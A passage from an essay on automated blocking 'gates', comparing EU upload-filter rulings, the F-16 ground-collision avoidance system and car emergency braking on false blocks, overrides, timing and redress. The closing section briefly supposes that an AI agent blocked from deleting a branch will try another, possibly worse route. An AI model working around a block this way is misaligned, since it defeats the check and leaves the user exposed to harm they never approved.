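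This is close to requiring that a gate's criterion be a question of fact. A judge interprets the comment once, and the platform then searches for what the judge has listed. But whether two comments are equivalent is also a question of meaning. If a court has ruled against the comment "Anna Gruber takes bribes", a search for her name and the word "bribes" would miss "Anna Gruber is on the take" and wrongly catch "It's a lie that Anna Gruber takes bribes". A language model could probably tell these apart, but only by interpreting each post.

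The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalent content "a vague concept". The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warned that the judgment could compel platforms to filter posts automatically. The Court's limits partly address this criticism, since an order can't oblige a platform to find posts that need an independent assessment. But a cautious platform could still remove more than the order requires.

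### Parody and the copyright filter

Copyright is harder, because the same film clip can be lawful in one upload and unlawful in another. A 2019 EU directive makes video sites and similar platforms liable when users upload protected works without permission. A platform can escape liability if it made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that their owners had identified, and acted quickly on complaints. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the duty to keep out identified works and the duty to stop works from reappearing after a complaint, arguing that platforms would have to filter uploads automatically and would block lawful ones.

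In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the EU Court of Justice found that platforms would often need automatic filters to comply with the copyright directive, since nobody at the hearing could name an alternative, and that filtering uploads restricts freedom of expression. But it upheld the directive because of its safeguards. A filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", and so could block lawful uploads, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The directive requires platforms only to make their best efforts to keep infringing works out, but they must ensure that lawful uploads stay available.

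Many filters work by *fingerprinting*. The software extracts characteristic features from each protected recording or film and stores them, then extracts features from every upload and looks for a match. A simpler method compares hashes, which are codes calculated from a whole file, but changing a single pixel defeats it. A fingerprint can still match when someone has reversed the picture or sped it up, and some tools can recognise a few seconds of a song.

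A match does not establish that an upload is unlawful. The user may have a licence, or the copyright may have expired. The upload may also be a quotation, a review or a parody, which the directive requires every member state to allow. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General who advised the Court in this case, wrote that recognition tools "detect content and not copyright infringements".

Suppose someone adds subtitles to a four-minute scene from a war film so that the general rages about his broadband. The picture and sound match the film exactly, so a filter that blocks matches will block the parody. Better matching would not help. The Advocate General pointed out that the risk to lawful uploads grows as tools recognise shorter extracts, because many short extracts are quotations. The warfarin alert failed similarly, because it could recognise both drugs correctly and still be wrong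 about the patient.

For known child abuse images, by contrast, context hardly ever makes a copy lawful, so a match nearly settles the legal question. Matching software can therefore be a good basis for blocking these images even if the same software is a poor basis for blocking another kind of upload.

### Manifest infringement

The Advocate General proposed that platforms should block an upload automatically only if it is *manifestly infringing*, meaning the infringement is obvious without considering the context. This covers exact copies and copies with changes so slight that the public would not distinguish them from the original. If an exception such as parody is reasonably conceivable, the upload should go online. The copyright owner can then send the platform a notice explaining why the exception doesn't apply, and a court can decide difficult cases.

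The judges expressed the limit differently. Borrowing from the 2019 case, they held that the directive can't require platforms to block content if the platforms would have to make an independent assessment to find it unlawful. For most uploads, the two tests should lead to the same result.

Software needs a more precise rule than either, and the Advocate General suggested a threshold based on how much of an upload matches. A ten-minute review that shows 20 seconds of a film matches for about 3% of its length, while a pirated copy matches for all of it, so a threshold of 90% would separate them. But the war-film parody also matches for its whole length. He therefore suggested letting users declare when uploading that an exception applies, and a person would then review the upload. This would prevent the parody from being blocked automatically, but pirates could make the same declaration, so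 someone would have to review their uploads too.

His opinion also contains a version of the third condition. He accepts a negligible number of false positives, but says the rate should be as low as possible. He adds that platforms should not automatically filter a type of work if every available tool would produce a significant rate of false positives for it. He gives no figure for "negligible" or "significant". He says users publish several hundred thousand videos on YouTube every day. If 300,000 of them were lawful, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block 300 lawful videos a day.

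Spain and France wanted platforms to block every match first and restore the lawful uploads after a complaint. They argued that an infringing copy spreads so fast that the harm to the owner is irreparable. The Advocate General answered that delay can also do irreparable harm, because the public may lose interest in a clip about current events within days. He also expected that many users would never complain, since they would not know whether their use was lawful. The Court agreed that the directive rules out measures that block lawful content at upload.

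The European Commission's 2021 guidance took the stakes into account more directly by letting copyright owners earmark works whose unauthorised upload might cause them significant economic harm. Platforms would have to take particular care with those works. Like the expected-loss rule, this would justify a block on weaker evidence when the possible loss is greater. The Advocate General objected to earmarking if it meant blocking uploads that were not manifestly infringing. He seems right, at least about who should estimate the loss, because a copyright owner has a reason to exaggerate it and loses nothing when the filter blocks someone else's parody.

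### Pulling up an F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. The F-16 has an automatic ground-collision avoidance system to prevent this. The system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it calculates that a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The system blocks the pilot's current course, so a false block is an unnecessary pull-up, which engineers call a *nuisance activation*.

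Such a system has three main requirements, which the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* ranks in order of importance:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make things worse, for example by rolling the aircraft the wrong way after a sensor has failed.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must hold back unless a collision is imminent.
3. *Avoid ground collisions.*

Preventing ground collisions, the system's purpose, comes last among its requirements. According to the project, this is because pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it then can't protect them. An unexpected pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts preventing nuisance activations ahead of recovering the aircraft. Avoiding interference matters in a fighter because its pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. Jessica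 Peterson, who led part of the flight testing, told Airforce Technology that the system was designed not to interfere with low-level flights or strafing.

The ranking can fit the expected-loss rule, even though a crash can kill the pilot and a nuisance activation usually just spoils a manoeuvre, because the rule has to account for pilots who switch the system off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious setting prevents 90% of crashes while it is on, and pilots leave it on for 99% of flights. A more sensitive setting prevents 98%, but pilots leave it on for only 80% of flights. If crashes are equally likely on every flight, the cautious setting prevents 89% of crashes overall and the sensitive one 78%.

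To avoid needless interventions, the system waits until a pilot would normally have acted. The flight-test paper describes finding that point using a version of the system that the pilot activates. In one method, test pilots dive towards the ground and start the recovery at the last moment they would accept. If the automatic system always waits longer than the test pilots did, it should rarely interrupt a pilot who is in control.

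It can't wait indefinitely, however. If an aircraft is at height $h$ above the ground and descending at a steady speed $v$, and a recovery uses up a height $h_r$, the time left to begin the recovery is

$$t = \frac{h - h_r}{v}$$

An aircraft that is 1,000 metres up, descending at 200 metres a second, and needs 600 metres to recover has 2 seconds left. Suppose that even the boldest pilots pull up with at least 2 seconds to spare. The system also has to allow for errors in its map and sensors. If it may overestimate the height by up to $e$, the time $t_{\text{fire}}$ at which it takes over must satisfy

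$$\frac{e}{v} \le t_{\text{fire}} < t_{\text{pilot}}$$

where $t_{\text{pilot}}$ is the 2 seconds that the boldest pilots leave. With an error of up to 200 metres, any setting from 1 second to just under 2 seconds works. With an error of up to 500 metres, the system would need at least 2.5 seconds, so no setting could both prevent every crash and leave every pilot alone. The ranking then decides the matter, and the system accepts some misses. A better map would widen the range of workable settings, which is a less painful solution than choosing between the two errors.

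Pilots can override a recovery once it has started. This reduces protection only slightly, because an unconscious pilot won't use the override and an alert pilot can usually see whether the ground is close. The exception is a disoriented pilot who is convinced that the aircraft is climbing.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. These saves are more believable because the system activates so late that the pilots probably would not have recovered on their own. The laboratory, which helped to develop the system, also says that it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. The saves alone can't establish that figure, because they don't include crashes that the system failed to prevent. Even if it had worked all 11 times an aircraft needed it, its true failure rate could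 be as high as 24%.

The laboratory gives no matching count of nuisance activations, so nobody can work out the system's precision from the saves without knowing how often it pulled up for no reason in routine flying. Nuisance activations were a concern from early on. In 1998, researchers flew more than 350 test manoeuvres, partly to find where the system might hamper ordinary missions, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a later development team wanted it to be "nuisance free".

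### Braking for the driver

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. In May 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a standard for these systems, FMVSS 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires all new light vehicles to be able to brake for other vehicles and for pedestrians. They must also warn the driver of a collision ahead, which gives the driver a chance to act before the car does.

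Most of the standard's tests check whether the car brakes when it should, such as when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. Two others check for false activation. In one, the car drives at about 50 miles an hour over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes in the road, which a radar may mistake for an obstacle. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars. The car passes either test if the automatic system adds less than 0.25 g of deceleration (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) to any braking by the driver. A car could therefore brake unnecessarily at just under this limit for one second, slowing by about 5 miles an hour, and still pass.

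These tests have an exact criterion and anyone with a track can repeat them, but they show very little about how often a car will brake for no reason on the road. Even for steel plates, ten runs without a false activation are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. More runs would tighten that bound, but they would not test how the car responds to shadows, overhead signs or a lorry parked on a bend.

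The $3/n$ bound applies to miles as well as trials, so to show that a car brakes falsely less than once in 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 miles of ordinary driving without a single false activation. Most drivers would tolerate a rate of one per 100,000 miles, since someone who drove 12,000 miles a year might experience one false activation in eight years. But 100 million such cars would brake for no reason 12 million times a year, sometimes with another car close behind.

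Manufacturers could collect this evidence by running new software in shadow mode on customers' cars and recording when it would have braked. The track tests would still be useful to check that every car avoids two known mistakes. A regulator can enforce a track test before a car goes on sale, whereas the road data would come from the manufacturer, which wants to sell the car.

The standard's future is uncertain. NHTSA amended it in November 2024 but kept the compliance date of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. The same month, NHTSA delayed the amendment's effective date. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold at the end of February 2025 while the government reconsidered the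 rule. As of spring 2026 the case was still on hold and the 2029 deadline still applied.

### How well the three conditions match

| | Online uploads | F-16 collision avoidance | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Same or equivalent content, with no independent assessment | Predicted path meets mapped ground, and almost no time is left | Sensors indicate an imminent collision |
| Time to verify | Seconds for the match, but days or more for its lawfulness | None beforehand | Almost none beforehand |
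| Evidence about errors | Must be low, but no rate set | Flight tests and a count of saves | Track tests |
| Override or redress | Complaint, human review and the courts | Pilot can override at once | Driver can usually steer or accelerate |

The condition that facts settle the criterion fits online uploads best, where the Court made it a limit on what the law can demand. The aircraft and the car also apply fixed procedures, but they apply them to predictions of a crash, which nobody can settle from the facts available beforehand. The F-16's designers dealt with this by making the system wait until the prediction is nearly certain.

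The second condition, that a verdict be easy to confirm, fits less well. A pilot with 1.5 seconds left can't confirm a verdict, however simple the evidence, and neither can most drivers. Engineers have to confirm that the system works before anyone relies on it, and investigators can examine the recorded data afterwards. So a verdict needs to be easy to confirm on the spot only when someone has time to check it.

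None of the sources from these three fields gives a measured rate of false blocks in ordinary use. The courts and the F-16's designers both treat false blocks as the more serious error. The designers wanted pilots to leave the system on, and the EU's legislators wanted to protect a right, so neither decision follows from the size of the harm alone. The expected-loss rule can include a right only if someone assigns it a weight, for example by deciding how bad blocking a parody is compared with letting through a pirated film.

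### Least interference

These fields also require a system to interfere no more than it needs to, which the three conditions leave out. EU law calls this proportionality. In the Polish case, the Court of Justice of the EU said that when several measures would be appropriate, the legislature must choose the least onerous, and that measure's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims.

Applied to a gate, this means blocking an action only if no milder response would prevent the harm about as well. For example, a rule that limits commit messages to 72 characters can satisfy all three conditions, but rejecting a commit under it would be accurate and still unjustified, because the software could wrap the long lines itself. Similarly, if the people who wrote the old branches reliably read their messages, notifying them and waiting a day would make a permanent block unnecessary.

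A milder measure should replace a block only if it works about as well, and the mildest measure is often the least effective. Poland had proposed that platforms should only have to seek licences, and remove works after a complaint. The Court accepted that this would restrict expression less, but rejected it because it would protect copyright less well. At Google, programmers ignored compiler warnings, which were milder than errors. A team that wants to replace a block with a warning should therefore find out whether people act on the warning.

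A team can compare responses once, when it decides what the gate should do with each verdict, and revisit the comparison if people complain. Comparing responses takes judgment, but since the gate doesn't have to do it each time it runs, this condition need not bring back the uncertainty that decidable criteria were meant to remove.

### Timing

A gate can also interfere less by acting later. When the F-16 system waits, the pilot may correct the mistake without help, and the prediction that the aircraft will hit the ground becomes more certain because there are fewer ways left to avoid it. Waiting can therefore reduce false blocks without better sensors.

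A gate could let an AI agent write a script that deletes a database, and block the agent only when it tries to run the script on the real one. Many such scripts will be drafts or tests, and a gate that blocked the writing would stop those too. The best time to block is as late as the gate can still prevent the harm, leaving a margin for its own delays and errors.

A gate that acts late has to be reliable because there is no later chance to stop the action, and the person it stops may have wasted more work. If an agent spends six hours preparing a release that a gate was always going to refuse, an early warning could have prevented the wasted work. The car standard suggests a compromise by requiring a warning as well as braking. The warning can come early because a driver can ignore it.

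Uploads are different because there is no single moment when they become harmful. An infringing film does a little more damage each time someone watches it, but blocking a news clip also does harm, because the clip loses value with each hour offline. The Advocate General would therefore have platforms block obvious copies before anyone sees them and deal with doubtful ones after a complaint.

### Redress for the person blocked

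None of the three conditions requires *redress*, a way to have a wrong block corrected afterwards, as opposed to an override, which lets someone proceed now. Under the copyright directive, users must be able to complain to the platform, which must handle each complaint without undue delay and have a person review it. Users must also have access to an impartial body outside the courts and, if that fails, to a judge.

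Redress mainly adds independent review. A platform that fears liability has a reason to uphold its own blocks, just as a security team has a reason to defend its own gate, so an outside reviewer is more likely to notice that the rule is wrong. If the gate's owner then corrects the rule instead of only releasing the one upload, people who never complained also benefit.

Redress does not make up for a system that blocks actions inaccurately. The Advocate General regarded the complaint procedure and the duty to avoid blocking lawful uploads as separate requirements, and a platform has to meet both. Redress after a flight is almost irrelevant to a pilot, who needs to be able to override the system immediately.

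When a system blocks an AI agent's action, the user often bears the loss rather than the agent. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a branch has no reason to appeal and will try something else, perhaps something worse for the user. The user can object only if they know about the block, so an agent that works overnight should leave a list of the actions that were blocked and what it did instead.
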